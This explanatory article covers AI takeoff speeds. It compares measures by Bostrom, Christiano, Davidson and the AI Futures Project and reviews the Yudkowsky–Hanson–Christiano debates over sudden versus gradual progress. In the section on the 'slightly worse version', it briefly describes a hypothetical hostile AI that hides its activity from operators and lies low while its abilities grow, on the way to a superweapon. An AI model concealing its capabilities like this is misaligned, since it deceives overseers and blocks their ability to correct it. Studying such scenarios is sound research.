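# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and what it shows when a system keeps answering people while capabilities rise quickly

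## What do fast and slow takeoff mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from limited influence or ability to abilities vastly beyond any human's, or to effects that transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described it as AI going "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". Nobody knows how long that would take, or whether it would happen in one leap or a long series of steps, and researchers have argued over both questions for years. They mostly argue in terms of "fast" and "slow" takeoff, but different writers use those words to mean different things.

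Speed matters because it determines how much warning people get and how often they can correct a mistake. In a ten-year takeoff, a government can watch a weak system misbehave, write a rule, find that the rule fails and write a better one. In a four-month takeoff, it may not have time to write the first rule. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that gains in capability could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them.

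In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and a regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. A laboratory must halve its final model's risk nearly six times to get under the cap, and each halving takes about three months even with every chip devoted to safety research. A six-month takeoff would leave time for only two halvings. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan based the scenario on forecasters' judgments, and the figures only illustrate why a year more or less could matter so much.

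### Start, length and shape

Forecasters use the word "timelines" for the question of when takeoff starts. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, separates this from takeoff itself in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where "timelines" means the wait until AI can automate coding or AI research, and "takeoff" means the time from automated research to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Forecasts of the start date can shift by years. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, used to put the median date for an AI able to take over AI research at about 2030, and in November 2026 moved it to 2027. The earlier date doesn't settle whether the takeoff that follows would last four months or fifteen years.

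A takeoff's length is the time between a chosen start and a chosen end. Its shape depends on whether the path contains a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability far larger than expected from the earlier trend, with no intermediate systems.

A takeoff can be smooth, with no sudden jump in capabilities, and still take less than six months. Suppose a laboratory's AI does the work of ten researchers on 1 January, and that this number doubles every two weeks. It reaches 20 in the middle of January, 40 by the end of the month, and about 41,000 in the middle of June, after twelve doublings. Along the way, the AI does the work of 640 researchers and later of 5,120, and people could in principle study the system at each of these stages, but only for two weeks.

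Suppose that a rival's AI stays at the level of ten researchers for nine years, until one new design takes it to 41,000 overnight. That is a discontinuity, and it arrives much later than the smooth takeoff did. A forecaster can expect almost any combination of early or late, short or long, and smooth or sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a smooth, short takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to want to ski down even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

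### Four measures

Four measures of takeoff speed come up often. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. Tom Davidson based his measure on the automation of tasks in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, his 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a sequence of milestones defined in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

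| Measure | Start | End | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's bands | AI reaches human level | AI reaches superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Christiano's output-doubling test | None: the test concerns the order of two events | None | World output doubles within one year, with no completed four-year doubling before |
| Davidson's task measure | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | No cut-off: the result is a number of years |
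| AI Futures Project's milestones | AI automates all of a leading company's coding | AI at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or goes on to superintelligence | No cut-off: the result is a number of months or years |

Bostrom's other bands are "moderate", for takeoffs lasting months or years, and "slow", for those lasting decades or centuries. The bands leave gaps (a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them), and Kokotajlo notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened at all are usually ambiguous.

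Christiano's test avoids that difficulty because it needs no definition of human-level AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At a steady rate, doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100%. World output now grows by something like 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. A "slow" takeoff would therefore include a period of growth at about six times the present rate.

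The same four-to-one ratio works for other periods, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, so Kokotajlo could apply it to history. Estimates of past world output contain only two apparent exceptions to the slow pattern. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The data for those millennia are thin. Even the industrial revolution was slow by this standard. People disagree about whether world output is the right measure.

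Davidson's measure uses the phrase "could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks", whose terms have specific meanings. A cognitive task is any part of work that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does, so parts of a plumber's day count. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. To automate a task, an AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the task. An AI that could perform every task would still automate almost none of them if the available chips could run only a thousand copies.

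Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. At 5%, one success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach the threshold, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. A fifth of cognitive tasks corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Bostrom starts measuring at human-level AI, roughly where Davidson stops. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought the more important disagreement was about that period. He guessed that the later one, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would take less than a year.

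Davidson turns this definition into a number of years by dividing the required increase in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) by its yearly growth. The required increase is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, with no help from AI, takeoff would take eight years. Letting AI speed up research and the economy cut his central estimate to about five years, and averaging over his uncertainty about the inputs brought the median down to about three.

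Those results are now out of date. In 2023 Davidson's own median for the length of takeoff was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He estimated that AI at the time could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and his model's median date for AI that could do all of them was 2043. The AI Futures Project has since reported that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and that newer data move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In Davidson's framework, AI that is easier to build also tends to take off faster, so his 2023 estimates of takeoff length may well be too long.

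The AI Futures Project's milestones describe what AI can do inside an AI company. An Automated Coder can do all of the company's coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) places this milestone at the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point where the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

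Forecasts that use this ladder of milestones are easy to misread because they start or end at different ones. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the original *AI 2027* scenario went from full coding automation to superintelligence within a single year. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Gan reports the group's estimate of 1.5 years at full speed, but that estimate ends at top-expert-dominating AI. METR starts counting later, when AI has already taken over AI research. A reader who treats these figures as estimates of the same period would see false disagreements and might miss real ones.

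### Abilities and effects

A more basic difference between Christiano's test and the other three is that his uses world output, which reflects what AI does to the world, while the others measure what AI is able to do. The speed at which AI's effects grow is usually called impact takeoff, and the speed at which its abilities grow is called capability takeoff. Davidson's measure is one of capability because it is defined by what AI "could" automate. If AI could automate half of all office work tomorrow but no firm installed it, the capability milestone would have passed without any effect on economic statistics.

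AI's effects can lag behind its abilities because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to approve things, workers resist, and managers hesitate to hand over decisions even when the system is reliable. Davidson considered measuring takeoff speed by economic growth, for example by the number of years it takes growth to rise from 5% to 30%. Anyone can measure growth, which he saw as an advantage, but he worried that abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks kept output nearly flat.

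The lag can also end abruptly. A company might keep its strongest systems for its own research and then start selling them all at once. Even without secrecy, a sector that starts small can grow steadily for years before it noticeably changes total output. If an AI sector makes up 0.1% of world output and quadruples every year while everything else grows at 3%, it is still under 2% of the total after two years, but nearly as large as the rest of the economy after five. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point about Christiano's test, since slow technological progress can still produce a sudden rise in GDP.

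### The quarrel over "slow"

Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes growth of 19% a year, and the term has also misled people about timing. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon recalls having long thought that a "slow takeoff" was one that takes more calendar time. Its proponents mostly meant a smooth one. Raemon suspects that smooth takeoffs would on average reach superintelligence earlier, because middling AI systems would already be helping to build their successors, whereas a sudden takeoff suggests that nobody put AI to serious work on AI development until near the end. If so, a policymaker who hears "slow" and assumes there is more time to prepare is mistaken.

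Raemon would prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", to "slow" and "fast", and would accept "continuous" and "discontinuous" if people would reliably use such long words. One commenter under the post had always heard "fast" as describing the slope of the curve, which makes the usual sense of the word reasonable, but agreed that "slow takeoff" had come to stand for a hopeful outlook in which there is time to fix things as AI gradually improves. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson also thinks "slow" is the wrong word for what he forecast.

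Replacement terms such as "smooth" describe the shape of a takeoff but not its length, which a regulator with an 18-month rulemaking process needs to know. The doublings in the invented laboratory were smooth even though each took only two weeks. Probably no pair of adjectives can convey both shape and length, so it is safest to state the measure, such as three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, or a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling.

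### Self-improvement, ECI and time horizon

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), compares it to asking an AI to create a better child, then asking the child for a child of its own. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the phrase for an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", while other AI companies, according to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, apply it to any contribution by AI to improving a model. Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years by the looser definition but has not begun by Anthropic's, so it matters whether someone using the phrase means a process that still involves humans.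 Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a common measure of AI capabilities. It is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates for each model from the model's results on many standard tests. Forecasters can plot the scores against release dates and look for a change in slope. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI.

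A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. METR's measurements are the best known, and AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* relied heavily on them to predict when AI would surpass the best human coders. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were looking for alternatives. They could not say what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

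## Why do some researchers expect a sudden jump?

Researchers who expect a discontinuity think AI progress could depart sharply from its past trend with little or no warning. Forecasters who plot ECI scores or time horizons assume instead that past progress helps predict what the next systems can do. There are several separate arguments for a discontinuity, and the oldest dates from the early days of computing.

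### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, considered a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and claimed that human survival depended on building it early. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reports that Turing made a similar prediction in 1951, that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".

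Good had already described how people might get there in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors were human for only about the last million. He concluded that the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a few per cent more than the baby. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, but thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

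The explosion depends on how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as good as the first designer. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement levels off at about 21%. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern rather than the second.

Even with steady gains, his argument doesn't imply a discontinuity, because it starts with a machine far above human level and doesn't cover what happens before then. Christiano, who expects a smooth takeoff, agrees that progress will be very fast by the time AI reaches human level. But he thinks weaker systems will already have been speeding up research for some time, so people will see AI become a good machine designer before it becomes a superhuman one. A sudden jump would require something to keep those weaker systems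 from having much effect.

### Critical mass

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the explosion could begin well below Good's starting point. In late 2008 he argued about this in a long exchange of posts with Robin Hanson, an economist who expects AI to speed up growth across the whole world economy, with no single project getting far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky restated his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which begins with the first nuclear reactor, the pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942.

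When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi ran the pile at a k of 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times, and then he shut the pile down. He had time to do this only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been about 0.6% higher, it would have reached 1.0006 even without counting those late neutrons, and the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster.

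Yudkowsky uses k to stand for how much further improvement an AI gets out of each improvement to itself. He denies that he is arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent, and uses the pile to separate three outcomes:

- With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose the improvement an AI gets is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work bring about 14 units of improvement, and adding those 14 units to the original work brings only about 0.00001 more.
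- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- With k well above 1 and quick reinvestment, one AI improves itself until it is far beyond human ability, by rewriting its code or renting computers that already exist.

The speed of reinvestment matters a great deal. A gain of 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, compared with a hundredfold for an investment that returns only at the end of the year. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to improve its software before it waits for a new chip factory.

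He also expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through, since the range in which it improves slowly and steadily might be narrow. In 2008 he described this as folding "a whole chain of differential equations" in on itself, so that it would either peter out or "go FOOM", his phrase for runaway self-improvement. *Why AI may not foom*, a reply to this argument, calls the model "somewhat handwavey" and points out that the passage before it contains only one differential equation.

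A more serious problem with the reactor analogy is that AI doesn't have to sustain its own progress alone, because human researchers are improving it too. A system that makes them 5% faster would probably come before one that makes them 50% faster, and progress would speed up at every stage in between. A jump would require AI's usefulness for research to go suddenly from almost nothing to a great deal, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that.

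Anyone measuring the pile also had plenty of warning. Each starting neutron leads to k more, then k² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. The total is 10 neutrons at a k of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Fermi pulled out the control rod in steps, and the neutron level rose and levelled off after each one until, after the last, it kept climbing. The equivalent in AI would be bursts of self-improvement that go further each time before they stall. Yudkowsky allows for such "smaller cascades". The people running the experiments could notice them, but outsiders might see only a slightly better product, or nothing if the laboratory kept the system to itself.

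Insiders would also find it hard to interpret what they saw. Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, but no theory of intelligence allows a similar calculation. Yudkowsky suggests that an incautious group might be pleased enough with a promising design to run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. That one decision could take the design past the threshold, even if its early results had looked merely encouraging.

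### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence brings high returns is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same gross anatomy, yet humans have been to the Moon. He infers that fairly small changes to a mind can greatly increase its power. He also sees no sign that improvements became harder to find as brains got better. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

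The mathematics of natural selection supports part of this argument. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. One that raises it by 0.03% has about a 0.06% chance and needs about 87,500 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, so evolution would have stalled if each mutation had added much less fitness than the one before.

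Critics can answer that evolution may have started selecting more strongly for intelligence. Yudkowsky agrees that it probably did, and that this could explain why progress seems to have accelerated. But he argues that returns are still unlikely to have diminished sharply, because mutations with tiny benefits would mostly have failed to spread, however strongly evolution favoured intelligence.

Christiano objects that evolution selected chimpanzees' ancestors for surviving and reproducing as apes, which has little to do with inventing technology, doing science or building up a culture. It isn't surprising that a small change could make such an animal far better at tasks evolution had never optimised it for. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they would probably pick up an easy gain of that size as soon as they could. The analogy would favour a jump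 if someone had bred chimpanzees for engineering for millions of years, with poor results, and one more small change had then produced engineers. The same objection applies to I. J. Good's lizard.

This objection defeats the inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI, but not Yudkowsky's more modest conclusion that intelligence isn't known to become much harder to improve around the human level.

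The analogy also depends on who shares improvements with whom. Humans pulled away from chimpanzees because useful human mutations couldn't enter the chimpanzee gene pool. Countries, however, can import knowledge from others, which is partly why China could grow faster than Australia. If AI projects copy one another, a single project is less likely to leave the rest behind. Yudkowsky expected secrecy and incompatible designs to keep projects from sharing improvements, though he admitted that Hanson's arguments and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had made him take the possibility of sharing more seriously.

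If Yudkowsky is right about evolution, AI should take a long time to reach the level of an ape and then pass through the human range quickly. Most of the early progress would be easy to miss because people are used to comparing a village idiot with Einstein. On that scale, a machine that has advanced from the level of a spider to a lizard to a mouse seems not to have improved. Yudkowsky wrote that if engineers took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 years to match modern humans.

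### A missing insight

In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected "a discontinuity at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory". An AI that can edit its own source code still has to know which edits would make it more intelligent. Until it understands that the way human researchers do, it may find a few improvements and get stuck. Once it does, it could work on the whole problem of its own design.

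The same could be true of abilities other than AI theory. General intelligence might need several parts, with most of the benefit coming only when the last one is in place. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has listed four abilities he thought AI still lacked: human-like understanding of language, learning that accumulates, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own mental activity. If a system were good at the first three and bad at the fourth, Christiano would expect it to be fairly capable already. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, have tended to think it would be far weaker than a system with all four.

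Neither side can settle this without knowing how such an AI would work. Most technologies have many parts and are still useful when one part is poor. This is a reason to side with Christiano unless there is specific evidence that intelligence is different. Hanson made a similar objection in 2008. He preferred to extrapolate from quantities already measured, and regarded Yudkowsky's claims about better mental algorithms as speculation. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who reasons from historical trends chooses a different history. Ray Kurzweil chose the growth of computing power, Hanson chose earlier economic transformations such as farming, and they reached different answers.

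Researchers can't tell from a trend that an insight is missing. They could measure steady progress on the other parts of a system without knowing that one idea would make those parts far more valuable together. At most, they might notice that systems with impressive individual skills were oddly poor at combining them.

### A faster route found late

Some inventions replace an existing approach instead of completing it. After Yudkowsky argued with Christiano about takeoff in 2021, several readers compared AI to transport. Breeders made horses considerably faster over the centuries, and someone in the late 1800s could have projected further gains with some confidence. That projection might have been accurate for horses and still useless to an investor in buggy whips, because cars were about to replace horses. Similarly, researchers might make steady progress with one kind of AI and then find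 another that improves much faster.

Christiano agrees that this happens often but doubts that it usually causes a jump. New technologies tend to start out worse than the ones they replace. Many bad cars came before the good ones, for example, and cars took over slowly. For algorithms, where one might expect a single clever idea to matter most, his rough estimate is that only about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. The rest comes from fairly smooth improvement.

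Sorting a list shows both sides of this. To put a million items in order, a simple method, insertion sort, needs up to about a trillion steps, while a better one, merge sort, needs about 20 million. But there was never a long period of slow sorting for a breakthrough to end, because people found good methods early. John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort in 1945, at about the same time as Konrad Zuse independently wrote down an insertion sort, and clerks and machines had already used another efficient method, radix sort, on the 1890 US census.

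The readers who favoured the horse analogy answered the point about bad early cars by arguing that a new approach gets little money and attention while it performs poorly. This leaves more room for a rapid rise once people switch to it. Its early versions would be visible in principle, perhaps as research papers with disappointing results, but there would be many such papers, and an outsider would have no obvious reason to pick out the one that mattered.

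### Brain in a box in a basement

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes combined several of these ideas in the essay "Brain in a box in a basement". He expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, because he doesn't expect large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to scale up to superintelligence. The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible and that it can learn without a data centre. He therefore thinks a small team with modest computing power could quickly take its system from unimpressive to superintelligent, with little further research.

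Byrnes thinks language models became useful early because they imitate people, so even a weak one can produce passable text. A system that has to work things out for itself might achieve little of interest until it was close to being able to do almost everything. The jump he expects doesn't require the AI to redesign itself, so it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's argument about k. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and that many of them regard the basement scenario as extremely unlikely or already disproved.

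One researcher who replied critically to Byrnes put the probability of a specific version of the scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team uses less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory has, and goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The researcher said the estimate wasn't very stable and might go up slightly out of deference to people who disagree.

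The critic's case against the scenario rests partly on investment. AI attracted heavy investment, as people who expected a more gradual takeoff had predicted. Those who expected AI to arrive suddenly had no particular reason to predict enormous investment in earlier systems, and Yudkowsky had expected no economic effects beforehand. The critic thinks this evidence favours the gradual view by about two to one, so someone who was 50% confident in a sudden takeoff should drop to 33%, but someone who was 90% confident should drop only to 82%.

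Language models have also improved at a measurable rate. The critic estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's performance by about one standard deviation on the human scale. Making a human brain ten times larger might add about four. If AI began to gain four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase, it would pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks, though probably not in days. The critic also expects new abilities to appear first in systems that use a lot of computing power, and in crude versions before good ones. Both would favor large laboratories over a project in a basement.

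The same critic who gave Byrnes's scenario a low probability thought a sudden jump of some kind was more likely. The critic gave a 10% chance that a new approach or a sudden algorithmic advance would produce at least two years' worth of AI progress at once before AI could fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance that this would happen at any time before AI became vastly superhuman. The critic thought that people working on AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility. Assuming that AI of roughly human generality arrives before 2035, the critic gave only about a 65% chance that it would come from language models.

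Another participant doubted that language models reveal much about whatever comes next, because many of the tasks they do well require little long-term memory. They expected memory and continual learning to be poor at first and improve gradually, but still thought AI's usefulness could jump. As long as a person has to check every result, better AI can't cut costs below the cost of checking. Once AI is reliable enough that people can stop checking, most of the remaining cost disappears at once.

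The success of language models is fairly good evidence against the older expectation that AI would do little in the world before it took off. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who accepts that language models are useful but denies that they lead to superintelligence. Further steady progress in language models wouldn't refute him unless they came close to automating AI research themselves. An observer would also learn almost nothing from that progress about a different algorithm in a small laboratory. If Byrnes is right, the public could keep using steadily improving chatbots until the new system was already superhuman, because a team with a half-working version would have little to sell.

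## Why do others expect a climb with visible steps?

Gradualists, unlike Steven Byrnes, expect people to buy half-working versions of a powerful AI, so AI would visibly change large parts of the economy well before anyone built a superintelligence. Robin Hanson argued for this in 2008 from the history of whole economies, and Paul Christiano did so in 2018 from the incentives of investors and engineers.

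### Many small inventions

Hanson compared AI to farming and industry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected many people to invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, each building on earlier ones. Gears led to steam engines, which led to railways. Industrialisation changed the world completely, but nobody could have named the day it happened. British output follows a fairly smooth exponential curve, with no step at the Industrial Revolution.

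Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. That now looks unlikely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. His argument could still hold without the copies, but only if AI progress comes from many separate improvements, each useful mainly in its own field.

Yudkowsky thinks events have refuted Hanson's picture of separate fields. In a published chat with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he points to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016; AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected; and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a surprising variety of tasks. These systems count against Hanson's picture more than they count against gradual progress, since GPT-3 followed a weaker GPT-2.

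### The slightly worse version

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which introduced the output-doubling test, argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power, so people would have good reason to build it as soon as they could. This argument doesn't depend on there being separate fields.

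Suppose a company could raise $20 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising $10 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, and so on back to products that earn ordinary sums. Economic growth would therefore have to pass through something like 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%.

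He answers several arguments for a jump in the same way:

- **Generality.** If general ability is so valuable, designers will sacrifice speed or cheapness to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak.
- **Slow adoption.** Firms take a long time to install today's AI and would install a very powerful AI quickly. Systems in between would take an intermediate time.
- **Full automation.** As AI takes over research, each breakthrough will need less human work. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with a stage at which people contribute a thousandth of an hour per breakthrough, so removing them altogether makes little difference.

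Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but denies that it must have almost as much effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and chimpanzees never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if regulators still take years to approve it.

Bitcoin is a poor example of a sudden jump. The design may have appeared all at once, but in 2010 the currency was small and hard to use, and it took years to become a big business. Deception is a better example. An AI that can hide only 95% of its activity from its operators has reason to behave well, because they would catch it, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical hostile system with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs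 to reach 800 to build a superweapon. It would do best to lie low for a year, so its visible behaviour would hardly change while its abilities rose smoothly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how long the gap between weaker and stronger AI will be. Christiano expects an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that it might come only a month or an hour before, because humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building crude AI in about 10,000 years, an instant on evolution's timescale. But AI already helps researchers a little, and according to Astral Codex Ten, there is no evidence that this help will stop growing for a long time and then increase suddenly.

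### When competition fills the gaps

If many well-funded teams are looking for ways to improve a product, they have probably found the easy ones. A cheap change that made AI ten times as valuable would be one that thousands of engineers had overlooked. Christiano says he is surprised when research yields something worth far more than it cost. An individual project can still improve suddenly when it fixes its own mistake, but the best system in a crowded field rarely does.

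Christiano thinks AlphaGo jumped ahead because so few people had worked on computer Go. In a second conversation, he, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to work out how big the jump was. Go programs had gained roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind put AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of the trend. Extra hardware explains at least two of those years, and the rating method probably exaggerated the gap. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead, then settled on about ten after calculating the lead in Elo.

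So a ten-year jump is possible when a large laboratory enters a neglected field. Christiano expects AI as a whole to be nothing like that, because companies will be spending enormous sums on every promising approach. He names some conditions under which he would be wrong:

- Investment itself might leap, for example from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.
- People might refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or be unable to, and then one day change their minds. He thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely in that case.
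- A private project might work for years without an announcement. The people inside would see gradual improvement, and everyone else would see a jump.

Yudkowsky adds a more general condition, that investors might be looking in the wrong place. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that somebody could discover but most people don't yet know or believe. If the path to powerful AI is a secret in this sense, one group could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million, even while others put a trillion dollars into other kinds of AI. Similarly, many people were building balloons and airships when the Wright brothers started, but few were working seriously on aeroplanes.

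A weakness in Christiano's argument is that, after any jump, a gradualist can define the field so narrowly that it turns out to have been uncrowded. Making a prediction requires setting the boundary in advance. Christiano sets it around tasks that people care a lot about, and expects a new approach to such a task to attract attention and money before it overtakes the old one. He considers the atomic bomb close to the most extreme exception, and even the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars.

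Competition can also work more slowly than he expects. In 2021 he said Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about ten times cost, and predicted that rivals would reduce the markup. He had already moved his own money from Nvidia to other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% over the year while Nvidia rose 70%. He admitted he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder, but said he liked the bet even more for the following year.

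### What history can show

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has collected many examples of technologies that improved smoothly, and chess programs also improved fairly steadily. Yudkowsky objects that anyone who wants a smooth graph can find an industry and a measure that produce one. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which one side cites the computer, which took decades to become useful, and the other cites the nuclear bomb as a sudden advance.

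World output is harder to cherry-pick, although it has flaws as a measure of AI. The two apparent exceptions to Christiano's "slow" pattern come from AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The researchers took historical estimates from Wikipedia, mostly by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, they calculated how long output had taken to double and checked whether any earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long.

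For the earlier exception, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, they had to extrapolate. Output had grown by $0.6 billion over 15,000 years. At that rate, the $1.8 billion of growth needed to double it would have taken about 45,000 years, well over the 24,000 that the test allows. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third exception. Output doubled in that period and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before it, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

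Christiano chose the four-to-one ratio because he thought it would exclude every plausible precedent. When he learned of the exceptions, he accepted that he was wrong, though he suspects that better data will make them less pronounced. There are only two exceptions in 12,000 years, but an economy goes through very few changes on the scale of farming or industry, and the shift to farming seems to have broken the slow pattern. Gradualists who cite the agricultural revolution as a model for AI may therefore be citing a fast takeoff by their own standard, even though it took thousands of years.

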